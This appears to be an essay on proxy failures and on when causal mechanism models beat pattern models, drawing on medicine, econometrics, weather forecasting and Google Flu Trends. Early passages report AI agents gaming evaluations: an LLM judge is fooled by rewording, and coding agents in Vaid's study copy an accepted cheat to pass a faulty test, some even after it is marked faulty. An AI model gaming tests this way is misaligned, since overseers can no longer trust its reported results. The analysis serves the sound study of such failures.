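An automated judge makes it practical to grade everything, but it is another proxy. In one case from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a change in wording alone raised the share of an agent's explanations that a judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent became no better at finding faults. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) recommends measuring how often a judge passes work that actually failed, and builds its grading rules from sessions whose real outcome is known.

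A small sample of true outcomes can correct a judge's scores. Suppose a judge passes 80% of a system's 10,000 answers, and experts check a random 200 of them. Of the 160 that the judge passed, 120 (75%) are good, and of the 40 that it failed, 8 (20%) are good. The share of good answers is then about 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 64%.

That correction may not hold for the next version of the system. Suppose developers optimise it until the judge passes 95% of its answers. The old correction gives 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.2, or about 72%, an apparent improvement. But the new system may have learned to write bad answers that the judge passes. If a fresh check finds that only 60% of the passed answers are good, the true figure is about 58%, lower than before. The experts therefore have to check a new sample each time the system changes.

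*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly advises developers to measure how closely the proxy follows independent judgements on a fixed set of tasks, both before and after optimising. A weaker correlation afterwards is a warning but doesn't prove harm, because the correlation also weakened among the employer's top scorers even though the test had selected them well. The average true quality is a more direct measure.

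In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how developers respond to tests. If an evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks that omits some of what society cares about, a developer has no reason to work on what is missing. If the evaluator instead draws tasks at random from a private set, a developer who doesn't know what the set contains does best by preparing for everything it might contain. This works only to the extent that the developer's guesses about the set match what matters to society. Each round of testing also reveals more of the set, so the evaluator has to keep adding new kinds of tasks.

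### Mistaken beliefs and mistaken objectives

People who judge by surface signs and developers who train systems on proxies both rely on a stand-in that worked under ordinary conditions. Diners have eaten well in crowded restaurants, and high average speed went with short journeys when people were driving. The two cases differ in where the error lies.

A shortcut is a wrong way of doing the right task. A program that recognises cows by the grass around them can be corrected with photographs of cows on beaches. Similarly, the doctors who prescribed encainide and flecainide wanted their patients to live but were wrong about what the drugs would do. The investigators in the CAST trial stopped using the drugs when they found that more patients died on them than on placebo.

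A system with a mistaken objective may have no factual errors to correct. The health program predicted costs well. More information about who struggles to get care would make its predictions more accurate and help it rank poorly served patients even lower. The self-driving cars raised average speed by exploiting a real feature of traffic, and a controller that couldn't find that feature would have done less damage. If the managers at Covenant Corporation already knew that throwing away the by-product would cost the firm money, telling them its market price wouldn't have stopped them while stored material still counted against them.

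Better understanding therefore tends to correct a mistaken belief but can make a mistaken objective more harmful. It doesn't always do so. Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model over-optimised no more than a smaller one. Claude Opus 5.5 could solve Vaid's problems but still followed the rule.

One way to tell the two errors apart is to supply the missing fact and see whether the behaviour changes. Vaid did something close to this by adding a note to the shared record, next to the accepted cheat, that the test was faulty. Copying fell from 86% to 44% among agents running GPT-4.1, and from 61% to 32% among those running GPT-5.6 Terra. Many of these agents may have taken the accepted code for a proper solution until they read the note. Among agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, copying fell only from 95% to 81%. Some of those that copied may still have believed that acceptance meant permission,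 which would be a mistaken belief about the rules. But most of the Luna agents still wrote code to pass a test that was marked as faulty in the record.

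## Whether modelling the mechanism prevents the failure

A doctor who wants patients to live but is wrong about what a drug does would benefit from knowing how the drug works. The same seems true of anyone who has trusted a surface sign. The argument for modelling the mechanism has three premises:

1. A mechanism stays the same when other things change.
2. A model of it therefore keeps predicting correctly in new conditions, including those that an intervention creates.
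3. People can check the model against the mechanism's parts, so they can find its errors before the outcome reveals them.

If all three always held, a mechanism model would prevent any proxy failure that comes from a mistaken belief, though it wouldn't correct a mistaken objective.

### Relations that survive change

In 1944 the economist Haavelmo used a car to explain why some relationships outlast others. Suppose we record how the car's top speed on a flat, dry road depends on the position of the accelerator pedal. The record may be very accurate, and a driver may need nothing else to hold a given speed. But we can't learn from it how the car works, and it may stop being true if any working part changes.

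Haavelmo said that such a relation has little *autonomy*, a term he took from the economist Ragnar Frisch. The laws of friction and heat have much more, because they describe some parts of the car whatever happens in the others. Autonomy depends on how many changes a relation would survive, not on how long it has lasted. The pedal record could stay accurate for years if nothing in the car changed.

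Economists now more often call autonomy "structural invariance", according to John Aldrich (quoted in Juselius, 2012, *Haavelmo's Probability Approach and the Cointegrated VAR*). According to a discussion in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, the economist Tjalling Koopmans used "autonomous" in a related sense, for a relation that can be taken from one model and used in another. An engineer, for example, uses the same law of friction for a car and a bicycle.

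The philosopher James Woodward built a theory of causal explanation on a similar idea in *Making Things Happen* (2003). On his account, a relationship between X and Y is causal if it would continue to hold under at least some interventions on X that affect Y only through X. A causal relationship can therefore have limits. For example, a spring stretches in proportion to the weight on it only until the weight is heavy enough to deform it. Mechanisms thus stay the same under some changes but not others, which is a weaker claim than the argument's first premise.

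Wentworth gives a practical reason to look for relations that last. Someone who has to cross a maze once can simply try paths. Someone who has to cross it many times, from different starting points, may do better to look first for a line of walls with only one gap, because every route from one side of the line to the other must pass through that gap. Wentworth compares such knowledge to a capital investment. Finding it takes more work at the start but saves work each time the problem changes, as long as the walls stay in place.

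### What a robust agent must have learned

These examples show that modelling the mechanism can help in new conditions. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proved that an agent able to cope with a wide enough range of new conditions must have learned an approximate causal model.

In their setting, cause-and-effect links connect a set of variables. An agent observes some of them, makes one decision and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and the variables. A shift is an intervention on the variables, such as fixing one at a certain value, or a random mixture of such interventions. The agent knows which shift has occurred. The theorem is that in almost all such environments, anyone who knows the payoffs and the agent's best decision under every shift can work out the causal links and probabilities of all the variables that affect the payoff.

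The proof works by finding where the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent bets on whether a lawn is wet and scores a point if it is right. We can't see the lawn, but we want to know how often turning on the sprinkler makes it wet. The true figure is 80%.

1. We turn on the sprinkler and tell the agent, which bets "wet".
2. We look for an intervention that would make it bet the other way, such as drying the lawn ourselves.
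3. We turn on the sprinkler with probability q and otherwise dry the lawn. The agent knows q but not which of the two we did.
4. We lower q until the agent switches to "dry". At that point both bets are equally good, so the chance of a wet lawn, q × P(wet | do(sprinkler on)), must be 0.5. The switch comes at q = 0.625, so the unknown probability is 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.
5. We do the same with the sprinkler forced off. If the probability is different, the sprinkler affects the lawn.

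The full proof starts with the variables that directly affect the payoff and works back in this way to their causes, then to the causes of those. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best ones, we get an approximate model that may miss weak causal links. The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine the payoff, so it covers betting on the lawn but not watering it. Richens and Everitt expect it to hold without this assumption. The theorem also requires the best decision to depend on the environment, since an agent that could always make the same choice would have nothing to learn.

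Much less follows for an agent that faces few shifts. An agent that bets only in ordinary weather could rely on whether the pavement is wet, and might never need to know about the sprinkler. Richens and Everitt expect such agents to have learned some causal knowledge, but not the whole model. Wentworth describes an experiment in which people adjusted the weights on a wheel to make it roll down a ramp faster. Because they had only one ramp, they could find good settings by trial and error without a theory, and they got little better at predicting how other settings would perform.

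The theorem also uses "learned a causal model" in a weak sense, meaning only that the causal information can be recovered from the agent's decisions. An enormous table listing the right bet for every shift would qualify, even though it has no parts that could be checked against the sprinkler. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will produce a robust agent, either. If the training data fit two opposite causal directions equally well, an agent can't learn from those data alone which one is right.

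*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for agents that pursue many goals in one environment. The environment has a finite number of states, all of which the agent can see and reach, and its rules don't change. Suppose a lever opens a door 30% of the time. We ask the agent to pull it 100 times and let it choose whether to aim for more than k openings or for at most k. A competent agent will choose "more than k" when k is well below 30 and "at most k" when k is well above 30, so we can estimate the lever's chance of opening the door from the value of k at which the agent switches.

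If an agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent on every goal with up to n steps, the error in a recovered probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For example, if P is 0.5 and the agent does at least half as well as possible on goals with up to 101 steps, the error is at most 0.1. The guarantee does not hold for agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues show that such an agent can make perfect choices that carry no information about the probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random.

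An agent that can pursue many goals may still lack causal knowledge. If two features of the environment always change together within a single step, the agent can plan perfectly without knowing which causes which, and would find out only if someone intervened on one of them. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues mean by it the probabilities of what follows each action, which is less than a full causal model.

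### Causal predictors in new settings

A hospital or a bank usually faces only a few of the possible kinds of change. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tests whether causes predict better than other features across real changes of setting. For 16 tasks, such as predicting who has diabetes, who is unemployed and who will die in hospital, Nastl and Hardt trained models on some groups or places and tested them on others.

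They used published research to sort the features. In the diabetes task, where the settings were racial groups, they classed sex, education, marital status and past smoking as causal. Obesity and diet were "arguably causal", since having diabetes also changes how people live. High blood pressure and heart disease were "anti-causal", because diabetes helps cause them.

The main comparison covered about 42,000 models. In all 16 tasks, allowing for statistical error, the models that used every feature were the most accurate in both the original and the new setting. In seven tasks, the models restricted to causal features did little more than give everyone the most common answer. The models with every feature also lost significantly less accuracy in moving to the new setting in seven tasks. The causal models lost less only in predicting hospital deaths, where they again gave everyone the most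 common answer.

Five tasks had anti-causal features, which are effects of the target, and in all five, adding them to the causal features also improved accuracy in the new setting. Methods designed to find stable causal relationships did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

Some of the gap arises because the restricted models had so little information. In two hospital tasks, Nastl and Hardt classed only 5 of 7,491 features as causal. They may also have misclassified some features, so they removed and added features one at a time and tried 500 random subsets for each task. They found one exception, in a task predicting whether students would answer a question correctly. Leaving out the skill the question tested made predictions in the new setting more accurate, even though that skill is clearly a cause of the result.

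Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that these tasks don't meet the conditions of the causal theory. Many of the features that Nastl and Hardt called causal had an unstable relationship with the target across settings, while many of the features they didn't call causal had a stable one. In the income task, for example, place of birth and race were labelled causal but were unstable. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels were wrong or there were unmeasured causes.

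They also give an artificial case in which using the causal feature alone predicts better. In a simple version, y = x + s·r + noise, where x, r and the noise are independent and each have variance 1, and s is 1 in training. A model that uses both features predicts x + r, with an average squared error of 1, while one that uses only x has an error of 2. If s becomes −1 in a new setting, the first model's error rises to 5 and the second's stays at 2. This shows that a stable feature is safer than an unstable one, but the calculation would be the same if x were not a cause or r were.

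The reply explains the results, but it somewhat weakens the argument for mechanisms. If we call a feature causal only after finding that its effect is stable, then causes are stable by definition, and we can't use causality to identify stable features in advance. Real causal effects also vary from place to place. Nastl and Hardt give the example of class size, which had a larger effect on learning in Tennessee than in California. A complete model that included the supply of teachers might hold in both states, but people rarely have one.

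All these tests concern prediction, so the results don't weaken the case for causal knowledge when someone has to choose an intervention.

### Between the statistical and the causal answer

How much a predictor should rely on causes depends on how large a shift it has to survive. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, give an example with exact numbers, which we can imagine as a study of schools. Pupils' interest in a subject, H, raises both the hours they study, X, and their marks, Y, but nobody records it. Schools set either more or less homework, so A is +1 or −1:

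- X = A + H + noise
- Y = X + 2H + noise

Each quantity is a deviation from its average, and H and the noise terms each have a variance of 1. An extra hour of study raises a pupil's mark by 1, which is the causal coefficient. In the records, though, marks are 1.67 higher on average for each extra hour of study, because pupils who study more also tend to be more interested.

Now suppose we want to predict marks in a school whose homework policy shifts everyone's hours by the same amount, up to t in either direction. The coefficient with the smallest worst-case error is 1 + 2/(t² + 2). This is 1.67 when t is 1, the size of the differences between schools in the records, and it approaches the causal value of 1 as t grows. The table shows the average squared error for three coefficients.

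| Coefficient | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 | Shift of 3 | Shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67 (statistical) | 3.67 | 5.00 | 7.22 | 14.33 |
| 1.29 (in between) | 4.10 | 4.35 | 4.76 | 6.06 |
| 1 (causal) | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The causal coefficient has the same error under every shift, but it has the lowest error of the three only under the largest shift. This is consistent with Nastl and Hardt's findings if the differences between their settings were modest.

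Anchor regression finds the in-between coefficient from the original records. It splits the prediction error into a part that varies with the "anchor", here the school's homework policy, and a part that doesn't, then multiplies the squared error from the anchor part by γ. Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved that minimising the total also minimises the worst error over all shifts up to √γ times as large as those in the records. The middle row has γ = 5, so it gives the best protection against shifts up to about 2.24 times as large. The analyst still has to choose γ, and the protection covers only the kinds of change that the anchor produced in the records.

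The causal coefficient doesn't always do better, even when the shift is very large. Suppose the new school sets the usual homework but its pupils' interest is 2 units higher. The squared error is then 21 with the causal coefficient and 10.3 with the statistical one. The statistical coefficient does better here because it includes the association between hours of study and interest. Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe a similar case in which the causal coefficient did worse whatever the size of the shift.

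A few results from the new setting can help us choose between models. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) imagine predicting skin cancer in a population with different skin tones. One model uses only causes, such as sun exposure. Another also uses a symptom that may look different in the new population. They proved that the number of new patients needed to tell which model is better is inversely proportional to the gap between the models' errors. Large shifts tend to create large gaps, so causal knowledge is most useful when conditions have changed a lot. If the gap is too small for the number of patients, no method can reliably exploit it.

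### When doctors had the wrong mechanism

These calculations assume that somebody knows the true causal effect. In practice people often have a plausible but wrong causal account. In the 1950s the American paediatrician Benjamin Spock's best-selling book on baby care began advising parents to put infants to sleep on their fronts. He reasoned that a baby who vomited while lying on its back was more likely to choke.

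Ruth Gilbert and colleagues (2005) later worked out what the studies available at different dates would have shown. Those available by 1970 already showed that the odds of sudden infant death were about three times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs, although the estimate was imprecise. Books kept recommending front sleeping until the late 1980s. They estimated that a proper review in 1970 might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in the United Kingdom and at least 50,000 in Europe, the United States and Australasia.

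The choking account left out the position of the windpipe. When a baby lies on its back, the windpipe is above the gullet, so vomit has to move upwards to get into it. Researchers still don't fully understand why sleeping face down is dangerous. Health authorities reversed the advice in the early 1990s because of the statistical link between face-down sleeping and infant deaths, and deaths then fell sharply.

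Howick drew a similar lesson from the CAST trial, but in *The Philosophy of Evidence-Based Medicine* (2011) he still accepts mechanistic reasoning as evidence that a treatment works if it meets two conditions. The causal chain from the treatment to an outcome that matters to patients must have no gaps, and the reasoning must allow for mechanisms being complex and not always producing their usual effect. Spock's advice met neither condition, because nobody had established that babies choked more on their backs, and his argument didn't consider what else sleeping on their fronts might do. Few treatments could meet the second condition without a trial, because a drug can affect the body in ways that nobody has thought to look for.

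Federica Russo and Jon Williamson (2007) argue that trials aren't normally enough either, because establishing that a treatment works usually requires evidence that it makes a difference to the outcome and evidence of a mechanism that could do so. A trial by Leonard Leibovici (2001) shows why someone might want both. He randomly divided 3,393 patients who had had bloodstream infections into two groups and arranged for someone to pray for one group. That group had shorter fevers and hospital stays, and the differences were statistically significant. But the prayers took place four to ten years after the patients had been in hospital. Hardly anyone concludes that prayer changes the past, because we know of no way it could.

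Demanding a mechanism can also delay a treatment that works. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis made the doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution. The share of mothers who died fell from 11.4% in 1846 to 1.3% in 1848, but many doctors rejected his explanation, partly because it didn't fit what they believed about disease. Surgeons used general anaesthetics long before anyone could explain how they worked. Defenders of Russo and Williamson reply that we may need evidence only that some mechanism exists, not a full description of it. That makes their thesis easier to accept but also less demanding, since a large and consistent effect in good trials is evidence that some mechanism exists.

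A trial measures the combined effect of everything a treatment does, including what nobody predicted, but only for the sort of people who took part. Knowing the mechanism helps doctors judge whether the result will hold for other people. It can also help researchers notice when chance or a flaw in the trial better explains the result.

### How well people know the mechanisms they describe

People can check a mechanism model against its parts, but they may not feel any need to. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets, cylinder locks and speedometers. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated their understanding again. Next, they answered a question that required real knowledge of the device, such as how to pick the lock, and gave another rating.

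People rated their understanding of the devices lower after trying to explain them. Rozenblit and Keil called this initial overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Ratings dropped much less for knowledge of facts, such as the capitals of countries, and didn't drop for the plots of films or for procedures such as baking biscuits, so people were not simply overconfident about everything. The illusion was strongest for devices with many visible parts relative to hidden ones, which suggests that people mistook seeing the parts for knowing how they worked together.

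Someone can therefore believe they have a model of the mechanism when they have little more than a list of parts. Writing out each step is a simple way to find the gaps. It won't reveal a step that is clear but false. Spock, for example, could easily have written out his reasoning. The participants were also explaining everyday objects, so engineers and doctors may judge their understanding of their own fields more accurately.

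### Whether the difference is one of kind or degree

Every model of a mechanism leaves its smallest parts unexplained. An engineer who diagrams a gearbox assumes that the gears are rigid, and a metallurgist who explains why steel is rigid takes the behaviour of atoms as given. Haavelmo similarly argued that no relation is autonomous in an absolute sense, because any set of relations might follow from a more basic set that would survive more changes.

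Wentworth still thinks there is a difference in kind between a model with no internal structure and one with any at all, even if it has only two parts and we don't know what is inside them. A method with no internal structure can apply to any system, but has to start again whenever the system changes. If a model has two parts, we can keep one when the other changes, though the model applies only to systems that have those parts. Others see a sliding scale. A formula that predicts how fast the weighted wheel rolls on any ramp is more general than a list of good settings for one ramp, but less general than the laws of motion from which a physicist could derive it.

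Each view answers a different question. A model either makes claims that we can check separately from the outcome or it doesn't, and the contest model of the gearbox makes none. How much protection a model gives depends on how many changes it would survive, which is a matter of degree. The account behind the CAST drugs had several parts that doctors could check, yet it gave no warning of the deaths.

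An ellipse, like those one network fitted in the orbit experiments, predicts a planet's path well until the planet passes close to another star. A diagram of the gears also has limits, because predicting the speed at which the teeth will break requires knowing about the steel.

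## When a pattern model is good enough

A mechanism model takes work to build and can still be wrong, so people often have good reason to settle for a pattern. Whether that is safe depends first on how they plan to use the pattern.

### Forecasts and interventions

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) contrasts two policymakers. One faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance. The other sees clouds and must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Both care about rain, but only the first needs to know what causes it. Marschak made the same distinction between engineering and meteorological problems.

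If X is the decision, Y the outcome and π the payoff, which depends on both, a small change in X changes the payoff by

∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X).

The first term is the value of the decision with the outcome held fixed. For an umbrella, this is large if rain is coming and slightly negative if it isn't. The second term is the effect the decision has by changing the outcome. Carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather, so this term is zero and a forecast is all we need. For a rain dance, the first term is just the cost of the dancers, so any benefit has to come from the second.

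Kleinberg and colleagues' real example is hip and knee replacement for patients on Medicare, American public insurance for older people. The operation relieves the pain of arthritis, but recovery takes months, so a patient who dies soon afterwards has had major surgery for little benefit. About 1.4% of patients died within a month of the operation and another 4.2% during the rest of the year. Kleinberg and colleagues predicted the later deaths from insurance claims. They estimated that operating on patients of typical risk instead of the riskiest tenth would avoid about 10,500 futile operations a year. The change would also delay surgery for about 38,500 people who would have lived.

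The prediction is useful whether an earlier hospital stay shortens a patient's life or is only a sign of frailty, because the surgeon isn't trying to change either. The decision to operate still depends on knowing that the operation relieves pain, but doctors already have that causal knowledge. Kleinberg and colleagues excluded deaths in the first month because the surgery itself might have caused them.

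A decision can look like the umbrella problem when it isn't. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* warns about models that doctors use to choose treatments. In an invented example, a hospital treats everyone with a certain cancer. Of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive, and of 100 with slow-growing tumours, 80 do. The hospital then adopts a model that predicts survival from tumour growth, and stops treating anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 50%. Without treatment, 20 of the 100 patients with fast-growing tumours survive instead of 40.

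Twenty more people die, yet the model seems better than before. Its ranking score, the measure used for the chest X-ray models, rises from 0.71 to 0.80 if ties count as half. The hospital treated survival as something it couldn't influence, like the weather, although its own decision affected it. Checking the model's accuracy would not reveal the harm, so the paper recommends monitoring changes in treatment and in patients' outcomes instead.

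### Weather like the weather before

Weather forecasting is the umbrella problem on a large scale. For decades, forecasters calculated the weather from equations for the movement of air, heat and water. Newer models learn from about forty years of records how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs both kinds. It introduced its first learned model in February 2025 and added an ensemble version, which produces many forecasts at once, in July 2025.

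Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that the learned models' errors are typically 5% to 15% smaller than those of the physics-based ones for most variables in forecasts up to about two weeks ahead. For rain, the improvement gives half a day to a day of extra warning. Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that, up to early September 2026, Google DeepMind's model had predicted the paths of that year's Atlantic and eastern and central Pacific storms better than the US National Hurricane Center, by as much as 30% five days ahead.

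These models still rely partly on causal mechanisms. They learn from reconstructions of past weather, which meteorologists make by fitting a physics simulation to old observations. Most also start each forecast from a physics-based estimate of the current weather. ECMWF still considers its physics-based model indispensable for fine detail, according to its *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*.

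In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested how well FourCastNet, an AI weather model, forecasts storms stronger than any in its training data. They trained one version on records from 1979 to 2015 and another on the same records without any sample that contained a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 or above. Since that removed a quarter of the data, they trained a third version with a random quarter removed and the strong storms kept. They trained each version five times and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

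The versions trained on strong storms forecast the Category 5 storms fairly well, though they usually underestimated their strength. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, nearly all their forecasts reached Category 5. The version trained without strong storms at first predicted that Lee would weaken, and never predicted more than a moderate Category 3 storm. Yet it was about as good as the others at forecasting ordinary weather and the paths of cyclones, so this failure did not show in its average score.

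Sun and colleagues also removed strong tropical cyclones from the training data for only one ocean basin at a time. The model could then forecast many of the strongest storms in that basin, apparently by using what it had learned from the other. The training data had always included storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these hadn't helped. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from condensing water vapour, while those storms draw theirs from contrasts between warm and cold air. A new storm is therefore close to conditions already seen if the same processes drive it, even in a different ocean, but a matching pressure reading isn't enough. Judging whether a storm is close in this sense takes some knowledge of the mechanism, even if forecasting it doesn't.

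Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared forecasts of real heat, cold and wind events in 2018 and 2020 that broke the 1979–2017 record for the same place and month. Most of the learned models predicted temperature better overall than ECMWF's high-resolution physics run, but the physics run was better on the record-breaking events at nearly every lead time. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if there were a soft limit on how extreme their forecasts could be.

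In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) object that the comparison was unfair because the learned models that Zhang and colleagues tested give a single forecast and are trained to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a day has a 30% chance of reaching 40°C and a 70% chance of reaching 34°C. The average is 35.8°C, so a model trained this way would never forecast 40°C, even with perfectly accurate odds, while a single physics run with the right odds would do so three times in ten.

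This explains why the learned models forecast too few records. It explains the size of their errors less well, because physics runs like these would also average 35.8°C on days that reached 40°C, unless they contained extra information about which days would be hot.

Wessel and colleagues compared a physics ensemble with two learned ensembles on heat records from 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the records, depending on the forecast range, were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the learned ensembles. After a simple statistical correction, the physics ensemble matched the learned ensembles on this measure, but they still gave better probabilities.

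The result depends partly on which reconstruction of past weather the forecasts are judged against. Two standard reconstructions contained about 623,000 and 796,000 heat records for the year, but only 317,000 were in both. The learned ensembles were clearly ahead when judged against one reconstruction and had mixed results against the other. They were also ahead when judged against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. The comparison covers one year and one variable, and Wessel and colleagues don't rule out that learned models have trouble beyond their training data.

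These findings are easier to reconcile if we consider the model's training data. A 40°C day in London is a record there but resembles many days in Madrid, so a model trained on data from the whole world may have learned what it needs. But if all the strong storms were removed from the training data, the model has no examples that resemble a Category 5 storm.

The same reasoning explains why learned models forecast a cyclone's location better than its strength. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that the better of two learned ensembles beat ECMWF's physics ensemble on location for about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025, but still made the peak winds too weak. A cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are common in the records. Winds as strong as a cyclone's peak are rare, and one of the main reconstructions also understates them, so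 a model trained on it can learn the same error.

Training a pattern model on the cases it was missing seems to help. WeatherNext Cyclones also learned from a database of past cyclones. On average, it predicts both the strength and path of cyclones at least a day further ahead than leading operational models, according to the abstract in Human Progress' *AI extends lead time for global tropical cyclone forecasts*.

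### Errors that come to light

A forecaster learns within days whether a forecast was right. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein made this kind of feedback central to *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied people who judge well under pressure, such as fire commanders. They agreed that we should trust an expert's intuition only if the signs the expert uses reliably predict what happens next, and the expert has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them.

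Fire commanders and experienced nurses often meet both conditions, even when they can't say what they noticed, but people who pick shares or predict politics years ahead generally don't. Kahneman and Klein warn that an expert's confidence doesn't distinguish the two groups.

Feedback can be quick and still mislead. In one story, a physician in the early twentieth century was known for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so his predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease.

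Clear feedback is useful only if somebody acts on it. Lowry reports that ECMWF's learned model was worse at forecasting hurricane strength than the historical average would have been. In August 2026, *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) presented a fix that adjusts the forecast after the model produces it. In tests on 2025 storms, according to Lowry, this cut the error to about a third. The correction doesn't yet cover the ensemble, which professional forecasters find more useful.

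Google Flu Trends received regular feedback, but Google made few corrections to it. Google built it to estimate from people's searches how many visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the same quantity from laboratory and clinic reports about two weeks late, and Google hoped to avoid that delay.

To build Google Flu Trends, engineers looked through 50 million search terms for the ones that best matched only 1,152 data points. With so many candidates, some terms will match by luck or because they follow the seasons. The engineers had to discard terms about high-school basketball, which, like flu, peaks in winter. The first version missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual flu season.

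Google revised the model that year and then left it largely alone until October 2013. From August 2011 to September 2013, the model's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and early in 2013 they were more than double the official figure. Google's repeated changes to its search engine are a likely cause. In 2011 it began suggesting additional searches, and in 2012 it began offering possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Both changes could raise the number of flu searches even if no more people caught flu.

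Correcting the estimates did not require identifying the cause, because each week's error helped predict the next. Even a forecast from three-week-old CDC data beat Google's. The table compares average errors, in percentage points of all doctor visits.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 |
| Past CDC figures with seasonal adjustment | 0.311 |
| Both combined | 0.232 |

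The searches were still useful, since adding them to the CDC figures cut the error by a quarter. Google's mistake was to use them alone and leave the model unchanged while the search engine kept changing. The October 2013 revision evidently didn't fix the problem, since an evaluation of the next season was titled *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*.

### Signs that nobody wants to fake

Clouds don't change in response to people using them to predict rain. A pattern that involves people may be just as safe to use if nobody gains by disturbing it. People with a fever, for example, had no reason to mislead Google with their searches. But political campaigns that knew journalists were watching Twitter have used various tactics to make their candidates seem popular there. Whether online activity is a safe sign therefore depends on what it is used for.

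The incentive to distort the data may also appear only when someone starts to use the pattern. Insurance claims predict deaths after a hip operation partly because doctors record illnesses to treat patients and get paid. If Medicare refused to pay for operations on high-risk patients, surgeons would have a reason to leave some illnesses out.

### Too little data for a richer model

A crude pattern can also be the best available choice when a better model would need more data than anyone has. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared three ways of predicting an outcome from several signs: weighing them in one's head, calculating the weights that best fit past cases, and putting them on the same scale and adding them with equal weights. The third method requires knowing only whether each sign is good or bad. The table gives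 the correlation between prediction and outcome, with the fitted weights tested on new cases.

| Prediction | People | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient is psychotic or neurotic | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Simple addition beat the human judges in all three cases, including the clinicians who judged the patients. It also beat the fitted weights for both groups of students. The fitted weights did better for the patients, of whom there were 861, compared with about 100 students in each group.

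Equal weights can predict better than fitted weights when there are few past cases. Suppose an outcome equals 1.2 times one sign plus 0.8 times another, plus noise with a variance of 4, and the signs are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1. Giving both signs a weight of 1 is slightly wrong and adds 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 to the average squared error. Weights fitted to n past cases are right on average but vary from sample to sample, which adds 8/(n − 3). With 20 cases this is 0.47, about six times as much as the equal weights add. The fitted weights predict better only with more than 103 cases.

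The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer uses this reasoning to defend simple rules in general. In *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), he and Henry Brighton describe managers at a clothing retailer who treated a customer as lost after nine months without a purchase. That rule classified 83% of customers correctly, compared with 75% for a standard statistical model that used more information. They also cite a comparison of 14 methods for dividing money among investments, none of which consistently beat splitting it equally. With 25 investments, the mathematically optimal method would need about 250 years of data to do better.

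Gigerenzer and colleagues later showed that Google Flu Trends predicted the rate of flu visits less accurately than assuming it would stay the same as in the latest available week. Because that rule has nothing to fit, it can't pick up chance correlations, such as the one between flu and basketball searches, and it adapts as soon as a new figure arrives.

Gigerenzer calls a simple rule rational if it suits the environment in which people use it, so someone still has to work out which rule suits which environment. Dawes likewise stressed that people are needed to choose the predictors and decide whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Those decisions often draw on some causal knowledge.

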